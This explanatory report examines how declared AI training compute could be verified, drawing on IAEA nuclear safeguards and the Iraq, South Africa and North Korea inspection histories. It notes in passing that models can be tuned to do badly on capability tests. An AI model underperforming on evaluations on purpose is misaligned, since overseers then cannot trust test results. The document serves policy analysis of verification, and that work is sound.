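# Verifying declared AI training compute when the verifier cannot stop a rival from building

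## What is a compute declaration, and what would it mean to verify one?

A compute declaration is a company's or a state's own statement of how much compute each training run used, and usually also which chips did the work, where, and for how long. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or one multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta released in 2024, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

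Governments are interested in declared training compute because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because the chips that supply it are physical objects in buildings. But the party making the declaration has the most reason to distort it. Verifying a declaration means that someone else establishes whether it is true. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes verification in general as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party", and adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight.

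A national regulator that catches a company lying about its training compute can, in principle, shut the work down, but a state usually cannot do this to a rival superpower, and an international inspectorate has even less leverage. Verification could therefore expose a false declaration without changing anyone's behavior.

### Two ways to calculate the number

A developer can work out training compute from the model or from the machines.

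The calculation from the model starts with its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and with its training data, which developers cut into word fragments called tokens. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction. That costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. Two plus four gives six:

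training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters on any one token.

The calculation from the machines needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. It is this low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

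Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 21 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.07 × 10¹³), which is also about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

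The two estimates match exactly here only because of the numbers used in the example. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 real models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Comparing the estimates would therefore expose a developer who misstated its compute by a factor of ten, but probably not one who understated it by a quarter.

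The inputs also differ in how much an outsider can learn about them. Chips and days leave physical traces, while parameter counts and token counts are trade secrets. Utilization and number format are also hard to judge from outside, and a chip's peak speed is typically twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A verifier might correctly count all 20,000 chips and know that they ran for exactly 90 days. If utilization could be anywhere from 20% to 60% and the format could be either 8-bit or 16-bit, the true figure could still be anywhere from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixfold range.

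### What counts as training

Both formulas leave open which operations belong in the total. This is hardest to settle for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. Most of the computing can go into producing attempts. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a count of the learning alone would miss more than 99% of the computing. Erben and colleagues would include both, because the generated moves had little value except for training that model.

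Language models have moved in the same direction. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used about 20% of its compute after the initial training on text, which they say is more than they would have expected a year earlier. The six-times formula leaves out the model's attempts during this later training unless someone adds them separately, while the chip formula includes them if they ran on the chips being counted.

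There is open disagreement about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model generated. Erben and colleagues would leave it out when other developers could reuse the data, since the data then resembles any other dataset. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should count it unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 such samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100.

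Discarded experiments are easier to handle, at least on paper, because the Commission and Erben and colleagues both exclude them. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a "parent" model, and the Commission also excludes the compute that trained the parent. A developer could therefore spend 10²⁶ FLOP on the parent without adding any of it to the smaller model's figure. Combining finished models can also make the count ambiguous. If a developer joins ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP into a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its component networks at a time, the result could be counted as 10²⁶ FLOP or as 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommend using the compute of the largest component, but they concede that this might let someone hide FLOP by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. If the developer instead merges the models into a single new set of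 parameters, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute, counting any shared starting model once.

These choices suit a regulator who wants to rank models, but they make an inspector's job harder. A meter on the chips counts failed experiments and customers' chatbot queries as well as successful training, so even an honest declaration will be lower than the metered total. A dishonest party would pass off its hidden training as part of this legitimate gap. Two honest parties with different rules for synthetic data could also each conclude that the other was cheating, so an agreement would have to settle the definition before the first inspection.

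### Why compute is only a proxy

The case for counting training compute rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that language models predict text better when developers train them with more compute. But Erben and colleagues describe compute as an unreliable predictor of performance on individual tasks. They cite a small model of 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a finished model can do better on hard problems if its operator gives it more compute for each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect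 proxy for generality and capabilities".

Compute is still used as the measure because the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Developers can run a capability test only once they have a model, and they can tune the model to do badly on it. They must plan and pay for compute in advance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that large-scale compute is detectable and measurable, and that few companies have enough of it. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

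So a verified compute figure is decent evidence that someone is attempting something large, but weak evidence of what they ended up with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even firm proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations does not show whether the limit addressed the danger that led governments to set it.

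### Knowing and stopping

A declaration can be incorrect, because something in it is inaccurate, or incomplete, because the party left out something it should have declared. Suppose a state declares the 20,000-chip run above, and inspectors confirm the chips, the days and the total of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the state is training a second model at the same time on another 20,000 chips in an unlisted building, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

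Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts. The first is showing that the declared uses of AI chips were what the party claimed. The second is showing that there were no undeclared uses, either in data centers the verifier knows about or in hidden ones. The second part is a different and harder kind of problem, because the inspector has no document to test and has to account for every place where chips might be.

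Both halves depend on access, the inspectors' practical ability to enter sites, install devices, see records and question staff. Access can be partial, and the host can withdraw it. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties can agree to treat a refusal as a breach in itself, and that a verifier may presume a party refusing access is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption is reasonable, but the verifier still wouldn't know how much compute the party used for training.

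Enforcement means penalizing a party found in violation, for example through sanctions. Prevention means physically or legally stopping the party from building or training, even if it wants to continue. Suppose a state declares 90 days of training, but power records show that the same chips ran the job for 150. The real total is about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the declared figure. The inspectors publish their finding and other governments impose sanctions, but the state finishes the model and starts on the next. The verifier has proved the declaration false, and there has been some enforcement but no prevention.

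Writers on compute sometimes conflate verifying its use with being able to stop it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists among compute's attractions that it is "excludable", meaning that someone can withhold chips because they are physical. It describes a scheme in which cloud companies would confirm that a developer had notified the authorities before granting it large amounts of compute. The cloud company would then both check the notification and be able to refuse the compute. A state that owns its chips and runs its own data centers doesn't need a cloud company's approval.

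### A reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August essay on what arms control can teach about AI, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side could carry out a training run above a specified quantity of computation on "covered" chips only if it declared the run in advance and allowed monitoring. The agreement would not limit how large a model either side could train, but it would give each side warning of the other's large training runs.

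In rough outline, national law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access, meaning a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

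Daley names no threshold, but if it were 10²⁶ FLOP, the 90-day example would need no declaration, while the 150-day version would, because it would cross the threshold on about day 145. The word "covered" also limits the agreement to chips on an agreed list. A run of any size on other chips would break no rule, so the agreement could miss it even while working perfectly.

Daley's essay assumes that the two countries want this bargain and does not try to prove it. Its argument is about how much inspection gives away to a rival. The bargain makes sense if both countries expect to keep developing AI, neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and both would rather give up secrecy than be surprised into an emergency effort to catch up. Daley grants that if a large enough lead would be decisive, the country in front has every reason to stay out. Some AI researchers do expect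 a decisive lead, so the assumption is contested.

How much a verifier could do with its findings depends on its power relative to the declaring party. The joint secretariat would be weaker than Washington or Beijing, as would a middle-sized country checking an American or Chinese laboratory. A weak verifier sees only what its host allows and relies on others to act. The United States and China would be rough equals if they checked each other. Neither could stop the other from building, but each could respond to a breach by speeding up its own work or closing its own sites to inspectors.

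A verifier may also face a rival that never joined an agreement. The verifier then has no declaration to check and no right of access, and must rely on satellites, intercepted signals and trade records. Even a working US-China agreement would leave some of this problem unsolved because, as Daley notes, a real regime would need the cooperation of other countries that host relevant chips and cloud services.

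### What governments require today

The closest thing to a legal duty to declare training compute is in the EU's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks if its model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way. The example run would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP on its fifteenth day. The Commission is in a very different position from a state facing its rival, because it regulates firms that want to sell in its market and can fine them.

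American state laws use compute mainly to decide whom they cover. California's law of September 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it covers the same models as California's. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, contact details and ownership.

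A 2023 US executive order went further, requiring companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 chips of the kind in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Far less exists between states, and no public agreement gives one country the right to inspect another's AI data centers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international system for reporting large training runs, but only as an idea that computer scientists are discussing. The most recent diplomatic text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and AI companies signed on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies,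 including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and leaves the text open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

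The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to keep the ability to shut them down, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It is somewhat unclear how far the signatories agreed on verification as a goal. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the word "verification" in a list of matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian version of the same sentence omits it. Neither version commits anyone to declaring training compute or letting a foreign inspector into a data center.

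## How do nuclear inspectors check what a state declares?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, have been visiting nuclear plants since 1962 to check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. This system of checks is called safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, describes safeguards as the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally.

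The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Inspectors look for diversion, the removal of that material for bombs or unknown purposes. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter diversion. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) says it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for "credible" assurance instead.

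### Counting the material

A state submits an initial report listing all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. Inspectors visit to verify the list, and the IAEA then keeps a running inventory, which the state updates monthly. The state also submits the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building and choose where to measure.

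The central check is material accountancy, which works like stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator measures the stock at the start and end of a period and records everything that enters or leaves in between. Any gap is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg and ships out 780 kg. It should have 220 kg left. The operator measures 212 kg, so 8 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may come from plutonium stuck in pipes and filters, from measurement error, or from someone taking plutonium.

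### How much, and how soon

A gap of 8 kg matters because the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from about that much plutonium, even after manufacturing losses. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity". For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), a significant quantity is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA also has timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a diversion. They roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

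| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

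The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Under that assumption, a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon components within ten days, while inspectors could take a month to notice and still meet their goal. The estimates leave out transport and final assembly, so inspectors would have somewhat more time before the state had a finished weapon.

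### Why measurement error sets a floor

Inspectors can count fuel rods and sealed drums one by one, so the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. A reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, which nobody can measure perfectly. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1% when such a plant closes its balance, or 8 kg on the 800 kg that passed through the example plant. Measurement error alone would then give a plant that had diverted nothing a shortfall of 8 kg or more about one year in six.

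Inspectors therefore need a higher threshold. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors follow a bell curve, they should raise the alarm at 1.645 × 8, or about 13 kg. But if someone removes 8 kg, the measured shortfall will exceed 13 kg only about 26% of the time. The missing amount would have to be about 23 kg, nearly three significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting it. They could lower the threshold to 8 kg and catch half of the 8 kg diversions, but they would then suspect the honest plant one year in six.

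The smallest loss inspectors can detect depends on the size of the plant. With a tenth of the throughput, the standard deviation would be 0.8 kg and a missing 8 kg would be obvious. Better instruments and more frequent balances help at a large plant, but some of the error is systematic, like a scale that always reads slightly low, and repeating the measurement does not average it away.

A cheater can also falsify the books, so that the balance looks perfect while some containers are empty. Inspectors can discover this only by testing containers, and the IAEA has a formula for how many:

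n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers someone would have to empty to carry it out. If 100 cans hold 2 kg of plutonium each, diverting 8 kg means emptying four. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must test 44. For a 20% chance, the IAEA's "low" setting, six are enough. A cheater who takes 80 g from every can would pass a crude test, so inspectors also measure some cans precisely.

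### Seals, cameras and cotton cloths

Inspectors use seals and cameras to show that material they have already checked has stayed where it was, because remeasuring everything on every visit would take too long. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't stop them from opening it. Simple seals carry a unique number and markings, and electronic ones log each opening. Inspectors also have to examine the container, since someone could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. Cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. A broken seal or a gap in the video doesn't prove diversion, and inspectors usually respond by measuring the material again.

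On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, take measurements and check the seals. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plutonium and for uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for other material, though they may make some visits unannounced. They sometimes inspect several plants at once, because a state could otherwise cover a shortage at one plant by borrowing material from another. On routine inspections, they can access only agreed "strategic points" and the plant's accounting and operating records. The state must also approve each inspector.

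These checks mainly test what the state declared, but environmental samples can reveal what it left out. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. If a state says that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5%, and the cloth picks up particles enriched to 60%, the state has to explain them. Inspectors could have carried the particles in on their own clothes, so they swipe their hands and clothing before they enter.

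### What the agreements allow

Most of these powers come from a comprehensive safeguards agreement between the IAEA and the state. The template, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), is usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Such an agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Routine access is much narrower, so inspectors have a duty to look for hidden material but limited means of finding it.

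Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA can seek a special inspection if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. This can mean extra visits or access to places beyond the routine ones. The IAEA must first consult the state, and it gets the wider access "in agreement with the State". It works by consent and has no enforcement power of its own (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) describes renewed challenges to the agency's authority to use special inspections, and even to its right to check that declarations are complete.

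In the 1990s, the IAEA began reforms after undeclared material and activities came to light in some states with comprehensive agreements. The reforms led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state accepts separately from its comprehensive agreement. A state that accepts the Protocol must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including research projects, uranium mines, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment.

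Inspectors can then seek "complementary access" to look for undeclared material or to settle a question about the declaration. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also take environmental samples at places they choose. The state may ask for managed access to protect sensitive information, much as Daley proposes for AI, as long as inspectors can still do their job. Inspectors may not use the protocol to check the extra information "mechanistically or systematically".

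The IAEA then evaluates the state as a whole. Its analysts work out the technically plausible routes to a bomb. They also compare the state's declarations with the inspectors' findings and outside information, such as satellite images, trade records and tips from other governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, argues that the IAEA works because of this cross-checking.

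The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use if the state has both agreements and nothing points to diversion or hidden activity. Hiroshima for Peace, in figures from the early 2020s, counted 72 countries with this conclusion. For another 105, the IAEA concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, either because its evaluation was unfinished or because the country had no Additional Protocol. It had found those countries' declarations correct but had not established that they were complete. Baker and colleagues borrowed this distinction between correct and complete declarations for AI.

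### Inspection by invitation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require safeguards in the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five accept them by "voluntary offer". The state lists civilian plants or material it is willing to open, the IAEA picks from the list, and the state can later withdraw material under the terms of the agreement.

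The five states with nuclear weapons offered to accept inspections largely for commercial reasons. According to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected in 1967 to a treaty that required only countries like them to accept inspections. They worried that it would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The offers were not meant to catch secret bomb-making, since the five states already had bombs.

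The IAEA's findings about these states cover only the selected facilities. For 2024, it concluded that material in those facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as agreed, Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. These states include the United States and China, the parties to Daley's hypothetical AI agreement. The IAEA has decades of experience with detailed inspection, but very little experience checking a superpower that might want to cheat.

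### Trying the tools on compute

Krawec assesses 24 IAEA tools for possible AI counterparts and discusses three of them at length, but doesn't take a side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The one closest to accountancy is the inventory listing that each nuclear plant submits. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering a data center's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low, mainly because no international body has the power to demand it. Krawec gives a medium feasibility rating to voluntary reporting by developers, which could include summaries of their compute use. A public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records rates high because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

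The ranking is roughly the reverse of how much a verifier could prove about training compute with each tool. A database of public material might show that a developer is building something large, but a verifier could hardly use it to check a declared FLOP figure. The IAEA uses open sources to supplement inspections.

Chips are the obvious counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. They are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them one by one. But while an inventory can show that plutonium is missing, even a perfect inventory of chips would miss a secret training run on declared chips, because none of them would have to leave their racks.

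A reactor may be a better comparison for a data center. A state can make undeclared plutonium in a declared reactor by inserting extra uranium and removing it afterward, without touching the declared fuel. To detect this, inspectors can measure the coolant's temperature and flow, then use them to calculate the reactor's power and estimate what it could have produced. In a data center, they would similarly need to know how hard the chips worked and on what. Material accountancy also relies on plutonium being impossible to copy, whereas anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file.

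Like AI chips, nuclear material has civilian uses, but inspectors can judge from its physical form how far it is from use in a bomb. Low-enriched uranium, for example, needs months of further processing. Chips have no such grades, and the same ones can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a day, with only a change of software.

The closest AI equivalent to a significant quantity is a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies thresholds to pre-training, the main initial stage of training, but only as a proxy for danger, because AI safety is not yet well enough understood to base rules on danger directly. The IAEA's significant quantities are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries. A compute threshold would become outdated sooner, because developers keep getting more capability out of each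 operation.

Timeliness goals would also be hard to set, because the time needed to cross a threshold depends on how many chips a party has. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while 100,000 chips would take 29 days and a million would take less than three. Monthly inspections would give inspectors several chances to detect the 145-day run, but a run on a million chips could start and finish between two inspections.

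Measurement error is also a bigger problem for training compute than for nuclear material. On the example run, the European Commission's 30% tolerance comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the amount that triggers the duty to notify. This tolerance is a reporting rule, and inspectors with good access might measure much more accurately, but their error would still be well above the 1% that the IAEA expects of a reprocessing plant.

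The seals used in nuclear inspections would be only partly useful for AI chips. Inspectors could seal a cabinet of switched-off chips and learn later whether anyone had opened it. They could also seal a working server, but it needs power and usually a network connection, through which its operator can load new software. Inspectors could tell from an intact seal that nobody had swapped the hardware, but not what the hardware had computed.

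Swipe sampling has no good counterpart in AI training. Computation gives off heat, but the heat soon disperses and leaves nothing for inspectors to collect later. Logs and power records last longer, but the party under inspection usually keeps them. A developer could store a secretly trained model on a few drives and wipe the machines that produced it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects more broadly that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, but evaluators who test an AI system's capabilities can't rely on that advantage. The objection is weaker for compute declarations, because an inspector can count chips and read a power meter without understanding the model.

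*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, and calls the IAEA's many layers of monitoring a "vital role model" because together they make violations detectable in practice. Several of those layers would work at a data center, including on-site visits, cameras and satellite images. But compute inspectors would have to do without environmental sampling, which can expose past work inside a building even when the records are false.

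## What happened when states hid material, refused access or expelled inspectors?

Most countries under safeguards never have a serious dispute with the IAEA. The six best-known cases of such a dispute, or of a weapons program long hidden from the agency, involve five countries: Iraq (twice), South Africa, North Korea, Syria and Iran. In every case except South Africa's, the outcome depended heavily on what other governments were willing to do about the inspectors' findings.

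### Who can act on a finding

Inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who reports to its Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's statute requires it to report the state to the UN Security Council. In practice, the Board decides when to report. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but didn't refer the matter to the Council until September 2026.

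The Board can withdraw technical assistance, but it has few other penalties. The Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must carry out, and it can authorize force. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The permanent members are the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and China. None of them has a veto on the Board, so it can find a state in violation over Russian and Chinese objections, but either country can then veto a Council resolution responding to the violation.

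### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex near Baghdad, and the highly enriched uranium that fueled them. Inspectors visited the declared buildings about twice a year. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the fuel again and found all of it in place.

The inspectors were right about the fuel, but in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which they had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium. Iraq was also building full-scale plants at two more sites. The main method used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had abandoned it for large-scale enrichment after the Second World War because it was inefficient, and few foreign analysts were looking for it. Iraqi scientists had also secretly made fuel, irradiated it in a safeguarded reactor and extracted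 a few grams of plutonium.

The program came to light because Iraq lost a war. In April 1991, the Security Council made nuclear disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq's first declarations still left out the enrichment work. In June, inspectors acting on American intelligence caught up with a truck convoy carrying the magnets away, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July. In September, Iraqi guards held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the team refused to hand back documents about weapon design. The IAEA then destroyed the main weapons facilities, and by early 1994 it had removed the last of the highly enriched uranium.

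In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq disclosed that in the months after invading Kuwait it had started a crash effort to build a bomb from its declared reactor fuel. Iraq already planned to divert the fuel when inspectors counted it in November 1990, and they could not have discovered that plan from even an accurate count.

### South Africa after 1991

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its government took them apart and joined the treaty in July 1991. Its initial report to the IAEA that autumn listed the country's enriched uranium but didn't mention that much of it had been inside weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in March 1993, after inspectors had spent more than a year checking the inventory.

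Inspectors had to establish whether South Africa had kept back any uranium. Its pilot enrichment plant had run for over a decade, and one bomb's worth would have been a small part of the output. The inspectors reconstructed what the plant could have produced by drawing up a material balance for its whole working life. The uranium-235 that went in had to match the total in the product, the waste and the equipment.

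The first calculations of the plant's output did not match the declared stock. South Africa then provided more operating records and access, and the IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared stock. Inspectors also interviewed former staff, visited sites of their own choosing and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. The government had destroyed its weapon blueprints but kept the plant's production records, which were more useful for checking the declared stock.

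The IAEA reported in 1993 that it had found no sign that South Africa's declared inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. It did not draw its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, until 2010.

No enforcement was needed, because South Africa had already decided it was better off without the bombs. The case is good evidence that inspectors can confirm a declaration is complete after years of secret work if the state helps them, but weak evidence about a state that wants to keep its secret. To clear itself in the same way, an AI developer would need job logs and power records for the whole period under inspection, so it would have to start keeping them long before anyone asked for them.

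### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea's initial report in May 1992 declared about 90 grams of plutonium. Officials said they had extracted it in a single operation in 1990 from damaged fuel rods at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Inspectors could enter the declared buildings there, and they took swipes as well as samples of the plutonium and waste.

Laboratories can work out when plutonium was extracted. Extraction removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 14% after three. Plutonium from a single extraction should all be the same age. The North Korean samples had several ages, which pointed to extractions in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium. The inspectors now knew that the declaration was false, but they couldn't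 tell whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms, so they did not know whether North Korea had enough for a bomb.

American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like hidden waste stores, where samples might have settled the question. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. China abstained. A year later, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that would have revealed the reactor's history.

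A bargain with the United States achieved more than the referral had. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze, but North Korea kept putting off any examination of its earlier nuclear work.

The bargain collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment program and the oil shipments stopped. In December, North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and the Board referred North Korea to the Council again in February. The Council did not adopt a resolution on the country until July 2006, after a series of missile launches, and it imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested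 a nuclear device on October 9. In June 2025, the IAEA still had no access to the country and was monitoring the Yongbyon reactor remotely, UN News (2025) reported.

### Iraq again, 2002 to 2003

The inspectors who had uncovered Iraq's program left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed out for nearly four years. In November 2002, as the United States prepared for war, the Security Council voted unanimously to send them back with the right to enter any site without notice. Iraq declared that it had no nuclear weapons program, but the American and British governments said it was reviving one. Their evidence included Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes, which the United States said were for centrifuges, and documents about a uranium purchase from Niger.

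By March 7, 2003, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its experts judged that the tubes were for rockets and that the Niger documents were forgeries. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no plausible indication of a revived nuclear program. The inspectors wanted a few more months to finish their work. The United States and Britain failed to win support for a resolution authorizing force, and invaded without one on March 20. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search the country afterward, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991.

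Iraq's declaration about its nuclear program was true, and the inspectors had come close to confirming it. They could not have proved that nothing was hidden anywhere in the country, and Iraq's record of lying gave other governments reason to doubt their findings. The inspectors could not stop a stronger state from going to war over a violation they had looked for and not found. Discussions of weak verifiers usually concern a different problem, a cheat that nobody can stop.

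### Syria, 2007 to 2011

Israel bombed a large building in the Syrian desert near Dair Alzour in September 2007. Syria had declared one small research reactor, near Damascus, and nothing at Dair Alzour. After the attack, Syria cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building on the same spot. Seven months after the bombing, the United States gave the IAEA its intelligence and said the destroyed building had been a nearly finished reactor that Syria built with North Korean help.

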